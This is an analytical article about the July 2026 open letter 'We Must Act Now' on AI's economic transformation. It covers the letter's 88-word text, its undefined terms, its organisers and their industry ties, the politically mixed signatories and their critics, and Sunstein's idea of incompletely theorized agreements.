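# The "We Must Act Now" AI letter: its unlikely coalition and its critics

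## The letter and how it was released

"We Must Act Now: A Statement on AI's Transformation of the Economy" is an open letter about the effects of artificial intelligence on work and living standards. Four economists released it on Monday 13 July 2026, with about 200 signatures from economists, AI researchers and technology executives. Sixteen signatories had won a Nobel Prize. The signatories warn that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in much less time. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare, but propose no particular policy. Axios, in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, noted that the signatories came from both the political left and the right. It also quoted an early critic, the economist John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who scoffed at asking policymakers to act "before they have any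 idea what they're doing".

### The text

The whole letter is four sentences in three numbered points. The Next Web, in *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*, counted 88 words.

Point 1 reads, in full, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The signatories don't say what an AI system would have to do to count as radically more powerful. They also attach no probability to the claim, so people who put the chance at 15% and people who put it at 95% can both sign it.

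Point 2 is that more powerful AI "could drive" an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". According to the letter, this could bring the risk of large-scale job displacement and the opportunity for major gains in living standards.

The ten years in point 1 refer to the growth of AI's abilities. The letter gives no number for the economic transformation, only a comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Historians usually say the Industrial Revolution lasted about eighty years, so a transformation that took twenty-five would still fit the letter's wording. The Portuguese daily Diário de Notícias told its readers that the change would take a decade or less, but that is the newspaper's interpretation.

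In point 3 the verb changes to "must". The signatories write that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now", both to "understand the economics of transformative AI" and to set up "incentives, guardrails, and institutions". The purpose of these is to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". Point 3, which takes up 36 of the 88 words, is the part Cochrane was mocking.

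The step from "may" and "could" to "must" depends on a premise that isn't in the letter, that either preparation is so slow or a late start so harmful that an uncertain forecast is reason enough to begin. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, supplied it in a comment for the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026): "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." A reader who rejects this premise can accept every forecast in the letter and still decline to sign.

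### Its terms

The signatories use several terms of art and define none of them.

*Transformative AI* usually means AI powerful enough to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is roughly the sense of point 2. Some economists use a much stricter definition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk, counts AI as transformative only once unaided machines can do every economically valuable task better than humans, though it calls the exact definition "somewhat fuzzy". Three of the letter's organisers, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, have written about something close to the strict version in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. They start from a prediction, which they attribute to leading laboratories and researchers, that systems matching or exceeding human cognition in virtually every domain may arrive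 within the coming decade.

The choice of definition affects point 3. If AI is about as important as steam was, people can argue sensibly about which kinds of it would raise the demand for workers. If machines do every valuable task better than any person, it becomes hard to see what would be left for them to complement. (Not impossible. A worker who is worse than the machines at everything may still find employment at whatever the machines are too scarce to do.)

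*Job displacement* means workers losing jobs or tasks to a technology, whether or not they find other work. A bookkeeper who loses her job to accounting software and is selling insurance a month later has been displaced, but may never show up in the unemployment rate. So a signatory can expect both large-scale displacement and near-full employment. In *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*, Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer recalled hearing a similar view from experts on a podcast series. Most of them doubted that mass long-term unemployment was coming, but accepted that most jobs would probably change dramatically.

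A technology *complements* workers when it raises demand for their labour, and *substitutes* for them when it lowers that demand. One product can do both. A translation program may make an experienced editor more valuable, because there is more machine output to correct, while taking work away from the junior translator who used to write the first drafts. The signatories want AI that complements "humans" but don't specify which humans.

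*Steering* means using policy or incentives to influence the kinds of AI that companies develop and use. Erik Brynjolfsson, another of the organisers, said in the release that people should guide AI to "complement humans rather than simply imitate them".

*Guardrails* is the vaguest word in the letter. It suggests limits on AI or protections around it, and the text doesn't narrow it further. Licensing AI models would count, and so would better unemployment insurance on a generous reading.

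### What the letter leaves out

The letter names no policy, sets no deadline apart from "now", and makes no body responsible for anything. The Next Web looked for numbers, bills or institutions in it and found none, and Platformer noted that it contains no specific ask. The letter doesn't divide the work among the three groups the signatories address, so an economist, a senator and a chief executive could each read point 3 and reasonably conclude that the other two should go first. It also sets no test of success that someone could use in 2030 to check whether the three groups had done what the signatories urged.

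The press release and news coverage made the letter's request sound a little firmer than it was. In the release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab described the statement as a call to begin building "policies and institutions", but the word "policies" is not in the letter. The Reuters report, which ran as BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026), said the signatories were calling on "governments" to create those policies urgently, where the letter uses the word "policymakers". Both changes are small and hardly unfair, but they make the letter look more like a request for legislation.

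The list of dangers is also short. Ajay Agrawal, another organiser, said in the release that whether AI "severely concentrates" wealth depends on how people redesign their political and economic systems. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist and AI pioneer, signed the letter and wrote separately that people should make democratic choices about AI rather than leave the outcome to market forces, according to *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026). Neither concern appears in the 88 words.

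Axios thought the organisers had won such broad agreement by keeping the statement "tight and vague". That seems right, and it fits Brynjolfsson's aims, which don't require 200 people to agree on a tax or a regulator. He told the New York Times, in remarks that Platformer reproduced, that the goal was to make economists and policymakers take AI's disruptive potential more seriously, and that better data was among the highest priorities.

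Some reporters went further and treated the letter as little more than an admission of ignorance. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, a report for Fortune, described it as a demand for the means to see clearly, rather than a policy platform or a set of predictions. That describes half of point 3, but people who wanted only better statistics would have had no reason to write about guardrails or steering. The letter also makes predictions, however hedged, since a signatory has to think that a change bigger than the Industrial Revolution is at least a serious possibility.

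### The organisers

Brynjolfsson is a professor at Stanford and directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which put out the press release. The lab studies how advances in AI affect labour markets, skills, wages and the behaviour of firms. Its web page *Economics of Transformative AI* says that enormous sums have gone into the technology while understanding of its economic effects lags behind.

Agrawal is a professor at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Korinek is a professor in the University of Virginia's economics department and at its Darden School of Business. Tom Cunningham is a researcher at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. Cunningham earlier did economic research at OpenAI, and before that worked as a data scientist at companies including Twitter and Meta.

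When the letter came out, Korinek, one of the four people behind its public call to steer AI, was on leave from Virginia and working at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. The release mentioned the leave. Reuters added that Korinek had joined Anthropic's economic research team in March, and Buie-Moltz's *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* gave the job title as head of Transformative AI Economic Studies.

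Two of the other organisers have more ordinary industry ties. According to author disclosures published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Agrawal directs a programme for early-stage companies, owns shares in several technology firms and sits on two company boards. Brynjolfsson's lab gets part of its funding from industry. It is hard to say which way such ties would sway them, because an AI company may like hearing eminent economists call its product potentially bigger than the Industrial Revolution but dislike their talk of guardrails.

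The letter condenses work that Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek had been doing together for some time. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek edited *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume of sixteen research studies on subjects from innovation and market structure to inequality and human purpose. Their 2025 working paper was a plan for the whole field. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, set out nine "Grand Challenges":

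- economic growth
- innovation
- income distribution
- decision-making power
- geoeconomics (economic rivalry between states)
- information flows
- safety risks
- human well-being
- transition dynamics, meaning how an economy gets from its present state to the new one

The letter is narrower than that list. It covers jobs, living standards and the speed of the transition, but not power, geopolitics or safety, unless the reader takes "guardrails" to include them.

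The wording also shifted between the paper and the launch. The paper opens by describing a gap between what AI can do and what institutions, skills and economic models can handle, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted on a blog about innovation. The three economists wrote that this gap held "the greatest risks of the coming decade", as well as the greatest opportunities. In the July release, Brynjolfsson described nearly the same gap and said it held "the greatest opportunities of our era". His sentence left out the risks, but the letter included them.

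### The release and the count

Reports differ on the number of signatories. On 13 July the Washington Examiner's *Top economists and AI leaders warn of ‘unprecedented transformation’* gave almost 200. Reuters, in a story that BNN Bloomberg posted at 7.23 that morning, reported more than 200, including 15 Nobel laureates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab release listed more than 200 names and 16 laureates, and most later reports used those figures. Nobody seems to have explained the extra laureate, but the difference could come from a late signature or a counting error.

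The list of signatories then grew quickly. Forbes (2026) reported close to 1,800 on 15 July, and Axios reported that the number was approaching 2,000 the same week. By 31 July, more than 3,000 people had signed, according to Diário de Notícias. That is the latest figure available. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's news list, which runs into November 2026, has no further announcement about the letter.

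The initial signatories are the roughly 200 people who had signed the letter when it was released, and nearly all the early coverage is about them. About 2,800 more people signed later, when the letter was already famous.

"We are driving in the fog" became the best-known line of the launch. Lichtenberg credited it to Korinek, presenting him as an alarmed voice from the top of the economics profession, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab release attributes it to Cunningham, as does The Next Web.

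Attributing Cunningham's remark to Korinek obscures a difference between their arguments. Cunningham said it was extraordinarily hard to anticipate what would happen next, and concluded that the time was right for a coordinated effort to "bring clarity to a confusing situation", which is a case for research. Korinek said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, that AI "may give us only a few years", and that nobody can improvise institutions halfway through. He was arguing for building institutions before the research is finished. Point 3 is compatible with both arguments, but the misattribution suggests that Korinek, the organiser on leave at Anthropic, was only saying the future is unclear, when he was arguing that uncertainty doesn't justify delay.

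The letter contained little to examine, so reporters focused on who had signed it. The Spokesman-Review's article, *Economists, tech leaders warn AI could bring ‘large-scale job displacement’*, opened with "many of the smartest people in the world", and The Next Web said the signatures were more interesting than the warning. Cochrane did address the text, repeating most of point 3 in order to object to it in a post on X that Axios quoted.

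## Who signed, and why the coalition was called unlikely

The phrase "unlikely coalition" comes from *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), an article by Mani Basharzad for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American organisation that promotes free markets. Basharzad applied it to signatories ranging from Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman to Alex Tabarrok, Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described a similar range, from the "left-wing" Krugman and Stiglitz to Cowen and people at leading AI companies.

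A coalition is unlikely if its members' earlier public positions gave reason to expect that they would not sign the same text. At least one past statement has to conflict with something in the text, so varied membership isn't enough. For example, a socialist and a banker who both sign a petition against a new motorway are not an unlikely coalition if neither has said anything that bears on motorways.

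A person's support for point 2, the forecast of a vast transformation, can also be surprising even when their support for point 3, the call to steer AI, is entirely predictable.

### Left and right

Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, was among the letter's most predictable signatories. He has spent much of his career studying how markets fail. In 2017, nine years before the letter, he and Anton Korinek, later one of its organisers, published a working paper on AI and inequality. It examined what AI might do to incomes and employment and how policy could compensate the losers.

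Krugman, another laureate and for many years a New York Times columnist, is just as comfortable with government action, so his being on the left doesn't make his signature surprising. His past view on the speed of AI does make it mildly surprising, because of point 2. In a March 2023 column, *A.I. May Change Everything, but Probably Not Too Quickly*, he argued that language models probably shouldn't have much effect on economic projections for the next decade.

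Cowen's signature is the best reason to call the coalition unlikely. He is a libertarian-leaning economist at George Mason University who had already criticized this kind of statement. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a single sentence saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a column that June, *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, Cowen objected that many of the signatories were themselves building AI. He also objected to the statement's brevity. It came with no white paper or policy recommendations, which suggested to him that the group "could not agree on anything more". He wrote that scientists who saw an asteroid coming would have some very specific recommendations.

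Nearly all of that applies to "We Must Act Now", including the signatures from AI companies. The main difference is that the letter doesn't use the word "extinction", his first complaint. He also hadn't become more supportive of government restraint in the meantime. The Free Press' index of his work, *Tyler Cowen*, lists a March 2026 column, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race". According to its summary, government may be tempted to put brakes on AI, but America's enemies won't.

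His views on jobs are easier to reconcile with the letter. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an interview published on 22 May, quotes him as saying that "AI will not bring mass unemployment". Two days later, in *Seven Ways to Avoid Losing Your Job to AI*, Cowen (2026) told readers it was "not crazy" to fear for their own jobs in future. The letter warns of displacement, not unemployment, so Cowen could accept point 2 without taking anything back, but point 3 makes his signature odd.

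Other free-market economists thought so too. In *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, the libertarian economist Arnold Kling (2026) asked how Cowen could sign when any libertarian could have told him the effort wouldn't end well. Kling put it down to "mood affiliation", Cowen's own term for choosing a conclusion because of the attitude that goes with it. Basharzad wrote that he was surprised free-market economists would call for immediate intervention on so little evidence, though not that they worried about machines, since David Ricardo had done so during the Industrial Revolution.

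Tabarrok also teaches at George Mason and writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen. In a December 2003 post there, he mocked the belief that labour-saving machines leave people permanently without work. If it were true, he wrote, we would all be out of work by now, because productivity had been rising for two centuries. That remark is old and about technology in general, so it is weaker evidence of his views on AI than Cowen's columns are of Cowen's. He still belongs in the unlikely group on point 3, but his signature and Cowen's are not quite independent surprises, since the two are colleagues who share a blog.

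Ferguson, a conservative historian at the Hoover Institution, is a weaker example of an unlikely signatory than the coverage implies. In April 2023 he wrote a Bloomberg column titled *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, which took seriously the warnings that advanced AI could kill everyone. You'd expect him to sign based on what he had written about AI, even though his politics might suggest he would refuse.

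That leaves the coalition with rather few people on the right. Commentators repeatedly cited the same few to show its breadth. FEE, Cato and Axios all list Cowen, while two of them list Ferguson and one lists Tabarrok. A commenter on Kling's post was glad that only two people from George Mason, a university well known for free-market economics, had signed.

The Nobel laureates don't add much political range either. In 2024, 23 laureates, including Daron Acemoglu and George Akerlof, signed a letter backing Kamala Harris's economic policies. Acemoglu, Oliver Hart, Simon Johnson, Alvin Roth, Robert Shiller and Stiglitz signed both that letter and, later, "We Must Act Now", so it is not very surprising that these six agreed again. If "unlikely" refers to views of government, it fits Cowen and Tabarrok but is a stretch for the list as a whole.

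### Doubters and believers

The division over how much AI matters is deeper, and it runs through people whose politics are close.

Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Johnson and James Robinson. The same year he published *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which became the standard citation for the view that AI's economic effects would be modest. He used existing estimates that AI could affect about a fifth of the tasks in the American economy, and that companies would find it profitable to automate a little under a quarter of those within ten years, or just under 5% of all tasks. He put the average cost saving on those tasks at around 15%. Multiplying the two gives a rise in total factor productivity (output for a given quantity of labour and capital) of about 0.7% over the decade. He then lowered the figure to roughly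 0.55%, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn and many of the rest would be harder.

0.55% over ten years is about 0.05% a year, and someone who expected only that from AI would not compare it to the Industrial Revolution.

Acemoglu was still using the 0.55% figure three weeks before the letter came out. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an interview published on 21 June, he also kept to his figure of about 5% of tasks, which he thought would add 1% or 1.5% to GDP. He said that really large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, and he doubted that it was near.

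Acemoglu sounded different the day after the release. *AI's Economic Reckoning*, a Washington Post newsletter (Guggenheim, 2026), reported that the speed-up in AI between late 2025 and early 2026 had surprised him. He now said AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. But he still called it unrealistic to expect AI to do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a forecast he attributed to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

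It is hard to tell how far he had moved, because the June and July figures cover different things. The July figure of 10% is double the June one, but it covers work that AI would be able to do, while the June figure covers only tasks that companies would find it profitable to automate. In his 2024 paper, fewer than a quarter of the tasks that AI could do were also profitable to automate. Guggenheim's newsletter also summarised him as saying that 10% job *displacement* was likely, which goes beyond the words it quoted.

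Acemoglu and Johnson, however, had been arguing for something like point 3 for years. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, they call for redirecting technology to help workers. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who refused to sign the letter, recognised the book's main idea in the letter's closing words. In his Noahpinion post *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, he also quoted Acemoglu's account of how he came to sign. The organisers had approached Acemoglu with an earlier version, which he didn't feel able to sign, and he then had "a hand in revising it". Smith guessed that the passage about steering was included to get Acemoglu to sign, though Acemoglu didn't say which words were his.

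This makes the most-cited name on the list less surprising. News reports presented Acemoglu as a sceptic persuaded by events, and the July interview partly supports that. But the organisers had also changed the text until he could accept it. Kling asked how someone known for thinking that AI "does not amount to much" could sign. Part of the answer is that the final sentence expresses what Acemoglu had wanted economists to say all along. The same is true of Johnson, who co-wrote the book.

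Yann LeCun's signature is harder to explain. The Next Web and *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement* (Nusca, 2026), a Fortune newsletter, both name LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta and one of the inventors of modern machine learning, as a signatory. Yet *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) reported that he had said in a May 2026 interview that there was "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and previous technological revolutions, and that AI was "just another set of tools". Ten weeks later he signed a warning about an unprecedented transformation. That is a more direct contradiction than anything in Cowen's or Acemoglu's record, and neither The Next Web nor Nusca gives his reasons. He may have been following his own advice. In the same interview he told people to listen to economists and ignore chief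 executives, who have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful.

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who also signed, had forecast far more automation than Acemoglu. According to The Star's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), Khosla predicted in 2025 that AI would replace 80% of jobs by 2030. Acemoglu expected companies to automate about 5% of tasks. Jobs and tasks are different units, but the two forecasts would be far apart in either one. "Unlikely" is therefore an accurate label for a coalition that includes both men. The letter's use of "may" and "could" made it possible for both to sign.

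Erik Brynjolfsson, who had told Fortune that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzled him, saw the signatures as a sign of a wider change among economists. "There's been a notable change in the profession," he told the New York Times, in an interview that Platformer quoted. The Star had also reported in April, three months before the letter, that economists' scepticism, which had bordered on dismissiveness, was weakening. Acemoglu's surprise at the recent models is further evidence of the change, since he had a published estimate to defend.

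But the change looks more like economists taking large effects seriously than predicting them. Platformer also described a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists from June 2026, a month before the letter. Only five expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs, while eight expected no net change and three a net gain. The survey was small and had no earlier round to compare it with, so it can't show whether opinion had moved.

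### Universities and companies

Economists made up more than half of the initial signatories, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). Many of these economists study technology. Ethier (2026), in *Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn*, found 40 business-school professors on the list, including six from Harvard Business School and four from MIT's Sloan School, and noted that they tended to work on AI, labour markets, innovation or entrepreneurship.

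They signed alongside people with large financial stakes in AI. These included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI chief financial officer Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind chief scientist Jeff Dean, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Diário de Notícias counted 55 signatories from AI companies and research laboratories, including 12 from Anthropic, 12 from OpenAI or its foundation and eight from Google. The list had passed 3,000 names when the newspaper published its count, and it isn't clear whether the count covers all of them or only the 200 or so initial signatories. The 55 would be less than 2% of the longer list but more than a quarter of the initial one. The count probably covers only the initial signatories, because SiliconANGLE had already found nearly two dozen Anthropic and OpenAI employees on the day of the release. If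 so, about one initial signatory in eight worked for one of those two companies.

The alliance seems less unlikely given that people at the companies had mostly said in previous years that AI would change a lot and that governments should get involved. SiliconANGLE pointed out that OpenAI had recently published a policy paper which, like the letter, called on lawmakers to create new institutions to deal with AI's risks. Schmidt had spoken about vanishing jobs in May at the University of Arizona's graduation ceremony, where students booed him for bringing up AI. He told them the question was "whether you will have shaped artificial intelligence", according to Financial Express' *AI to become more powerful in 10 years?*. His earlier words fit the letter better than Krugman's do. Whether companies gain from such warnings is a separate issue, because a commercial interest would not make the letter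 contradict their public positions.

The two groups also overlap. Korinek, for example, is on leave at Anthropic, and the companies' chief economists belong to the same profession as the professors. Jerry Yang, the co-founder of Yahoo, signed the letter, and Brynjolfsson holds the Stanford professorship named after Yang and Akiko Yamazaki. None of this is improper, but it means that many of these people already knew one another and worked on the same questions, so the label "unlikely" doesn't fit here.

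### Former officials

Several signatories had held senior government jobs, and what most of them had done or said about AI pointed towards signing.

Jason Furman chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers when the White House published a report on AI, automation and the economy in December 2016. Gina Raimondo was President Biden's commerce secretary when her department set up the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Gita Gopinath, then second-in-command of the International Monetary Fund, warned in a 2024 speech that AI could make the next economic downturn worse. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman and Nobel laureate, is known for his work on banking crises rather than technology. His signature adds prestige to the list, but it contradicts little in his record.

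Dean Ball is the group's one clear link to the Trump administration. The other officials best known for work on AI came from Democratic administrations or an international body. Ball worked on AI policy in President Trump's White House in 2025 and helped draft its AI Action Plan, which emphasized removing obstacles to American AI development. The year before, he had been a prominent critic of SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Given that record, one would have expected him to be wary of "guardrails".

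### Who is missing

The initial signatories are mainly economists and people in technology, and the best-known policymakers among them had left office. The launch coverage names no serving minister or legislator as a signatory. Politicians were interested in the subject, and Guggenheim reported that House Democrats had planned a listening session on AI policy, with jobs on the agenda, for the day after the release. But a senior Democratic aide told him there was little sense in negotiating over a text before the next Congress, and that kind of caution would also discourage politicians from signing the letter.

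The absence of unions is more telling, because they represent people who might lose their jobs. No union leader appears in the coverage, although unions had backed another statement on AI a few months earlier, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, as well as the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. That alliance is arguably stranger than the one between Krugman and Cowen, who are both economists and well-known columnists.

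Early reports mention signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the start-up Thinking Machines, which had two. They mention no one from Elon Musk's xAI or from a Chinese laboratory, and LeCun had already left Meta. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said in May that executives who linked AI to job losses were being "too lazy". By the end of July, however, Diário de Notícias found more than 300 signatories from business generally, including people at Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft.

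The reports also leave out the heads of the three biggest American laboratories. They name Clark, Friar and Dean, but not Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis's absence can hardly reflect doubt about the forecast, since the day after the release he posted an essay suggesting that AI's impact might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and proposing a body to test the most advanced models.

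The list is geographically wide but selective. The Next Web noted a strong European contingent, from the London School of Economics to Bocconi in Milan, and Diário de Notícias counted about 30 people from Stanford, 25 from Harvard and around 20 each from MIT and the University of Toronto. In his 2023 column, Cowen asked why no community bankers or car dealership owners had signed the extinction statement, and why its signatories came from so few American states. The same questions could also be asked about "We Must Act Now", which Cowen signed three years later.

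## What signatories meant by the same words

Cowen interviewed Acemoglu for his podcast on 15 July, two days after the release. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), they disagree about much of what point 3 covers. Acemoglu had written in a new book that automation "severs the link between mass production and shared prosperity". Cowen replied that automation had created that link, and said, "I just think it's great." By his figures, workers' share of American income had fallen from 62% to 60%, which he called hardly a tragedy. Acemoglu answered that he did not object to automation as long as companies also created new kinds of work for people, and that he worried AI would bring too little of it.

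Both had just signed a call to steer AI in a direction that complements humans, and neither had to misread it to do so.

### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a statement or decision without accepting one another's reasons for it, or sometimes its consequences. Sunstein (1994) used the idea in a set of Harvard lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, to explain how law can work among people who disagree about basic values. For example, one supporter of protecting endangered species may think people have obligations to nature, another may want stable ecosystems, and a third may hope that some obscure plant will yield a medicine. All three can back the same law without settling who is right.

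Sunstein was mostly interested in agreement on particular results, such as who wins a lawsuit. Judges have to decide many cases quickly, and they can often agree on an outcome and a modest reason for it while disagreeing about justice. The abstract of *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes the method as moving to something more particular when people disagree about an abstraction.

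"We Must Act Now" instead kept its wording general. Economists who would have quarrelled over a tax or a licensing rule agreed on "incentives, guardrails, and institutions". Sunstein also described this kind of agreement, which he called incompletely *specified*. For example, people favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Legislators have often managed to create a regulatory agency only by agreeing that its rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving somebody else to decide what that means.

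So the letter fits Sunstein's idea, though not the version he mainly defended. When legislators write "feasible" into a statute, the vague law is workable because an agency has the power and the duty to define the word, but nobody has that job for "guardrails".

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) had already proposed using Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement in AI policy. The paper called for researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with those who worry about much more powerful future systems. It argued that such agreements suit cases where people share an urgent practical problem but can't soon resolve a disagreement. The signatories could fairly claim this described them, since nobody can settle this year how large AI's economic effects will be.

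But Stix and Maas proposed cooperation on selected policy projects. One of their historical models was the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists maintained strong consensus on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. The signatories of "We Must Act Now" have the diversity that Stix and Maas hoped for, but they have no such policy project.

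Employees of leading AI laboratories published a different open letter the same month, and it comes closer to what Sunstein had in mind. According to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), they asked for groundwork that would make it possible to control the pace of AI development later. They didn't spell out the full danger, so people could sign for almost any reason, even if they thought it was too early to intervene, as long as they wanted that groundwork laid.

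### The draft that Acemoglu would not sign

*Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (Smith, 2026) quotes a post in which Acemoglu wrote about revising the draft without saying what had been wrong with the first version. Acemoglu went on to say that he wholeheartedly agreed with the ending and had been arguing for it for over a decade.

Smith's guess that the words about steering were Acemoglu's is reasonable, but Brynjolfsson used much the same language in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release, so the idea of complementing humans may have been in the draft before Acemoglu saw it. Acemoglu also had reason to avoid a firm prediction of something larger than the Industrial Revolution, because it would have contradicted his published forecast of modest effects.

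The hedges could therefore be Acemoglu's. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author, agreed with point 1 but thought "may" and "could" were too timid (McAfee 2026, *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*). A sceptic would have wanted those verbs. But there is no direct evidence that Acemoglu asked for them, or for Smith's guess, and only the first draft could settle the question.

The letter's ending is closer to Acemoglu's views than to Cowen's, so Cowen had to compromise more to sign it. Sunstein mentioned in a footnote that members of a group bargain when some want a broad theory written into a decision and others want a narrow one. Point 3 recognisably contains Acemoglu's broad theory that AI needs a push towards helping workers, but not Cowen's view that automation is how ordinary people became prosperous, unless "major gains in living standards" counts.

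### What they said they wanted

Acemoglu has explained his reading in the most detail. He objects to the AI industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (systems that match people in every area), calling it "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". He wants developers to build what he calls pro-worker AI, which gives people the information and expertise to do new or more sophisticated tasks. His examples on Cowen's podcast included nurses and electricians who could take on more than they do now.

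Cowen asked Acemoglu how the government would enforce this, and whether a regulator would look at how a company such as Stripe, the payments firm, was using AI and approve it only if it helped the workers. "Absolutely not," Acemoglu said, adding that he had never argued for that. He thought the change had to start with the aspirations of entrepreneurs and technology companies, with public policy in a supporting role.

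Several critics took "steer" to mean something stronger than that. The economist David Henderson agreed with points 1 and 2 but wrote in *This is something* that the word "sounds an awful lot like government control". McAfee detected "more than a whiff of dirigisme", or state direction of the economy. On the Cato Institute's podcast, Bourne worried that "complements", coming so soon after "job displacement", implied that governments should prevent automation.

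The critics seem to have misread Acemoglu's intentions, but their reading of what the text permits is fair. Bourne said at least two signatories, whom he chose not to name, supported requiring developers to convince a regulator that an advanced model was safe before releasing it.

Some signatories wanted a stronger letter. Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, told Guggenheim that the statement was "too weak" because it established no principle for the government to pursue. He thinks companies can choose how to design AI and should design it to augment workers instead of replacing them. Acemoglu wants similar technology.

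Yoshua Bengio cared more about who decides. He preferred democratic choices to market forces because, as Global News quoted him, the market risked "leaving most citizens behind". That preference could justify a strict or a very permissive AI law, provided that voters had a say in it.

Agrawal was concerned about institutions in general, which he said in the release had been built for a world without "high-fidelity prediction", where accurate predictions were hard to get. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate at New York University, said it was uncertain when the effects would arrive and how strong they would be, and wanted an "all hands on deck" effort to steer AI well. Neither backed a particular law in these comments.

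Christian Catalini, another signatory, stresses openness and competition. In *Intelligence wants to be free*, he drew on his experience with Libra, Facebook's abandoned digital currency, to argue that open networks eventually win, though in unexpected ways and never in the same format as the centralised product. Someone who hopes for that outcome has reason to fear guardrails that only the largest AI companies can afford.

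In 2025 Dean Ball criticised a statement in favour of a moratorium on AI development for its lack of detail about how to carry one out, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. He then signed this letter, which has even less detail. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a moratorium is a drastic measure and a person who endorses one should have some idea of how it would work. A general call to understand AI and build institutions is a much smaller request.

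Neither Cowen nor Tabarrok seems to have said publicly why he signed, but the podcast gives some idea of what Cowen could have meant by accepting point 2. He told Acemoglu that he completely rejected "the crazy utopian or dystopian estimates" of AI's effects, and suggested that it was reasonable to expect an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year. Over ten years that would leave output about 5% higher than otherwise, which is valuable but nothing like an industrial revolution. Acemoglu said he would raise his own estimates only a little. So two days after the letter's release, two of its best-known signatories were treating its central forecast as possible but didn't expect it to come true.

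In their launch coverage, neither Axios nor Guggenheim quoted Krugman, Ferguson or Stiglitz on why they had signed. Stiglitz's earlier work on AI and inequality and Ferguson's column about the dangers of advanced AI suggest motives, but they can't show how either man interpreted "guardrails".

### Three policies

The differences become clearer with actual policies.

If a government required AI companies to publish anonymised figures on which tasks people use their products for, economists could compare these with data on jobs and wages. Lichtenberg reported that Brynjolfsson already runs a dashboard with the payroll company ADP that tracks 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. Figures on AI use would help explain the dashboard's results.

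Taxing labour and capital equally would remove the tax incentive for automation that saves nothing before tax, and no official would have to decide which software is good for workers. Suppose an employer can pay a worker $50,000 or buy software that does the same job for $55,000. With a 25% tax on the wage and a 5% tax on the software, the worker costs $62,500 and the software $57,750, so the employer automates. With a 15% tax on each, the worker costs $57,500 and the software $63,250, so the employer keeps the worker.

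The last policy is the one that Bourne described, in which developers need government approval before they release an advanced model.

The table matches these policies with the readings above. The answers are inferences from what each signatory said, not positions they have taken on these proposals.

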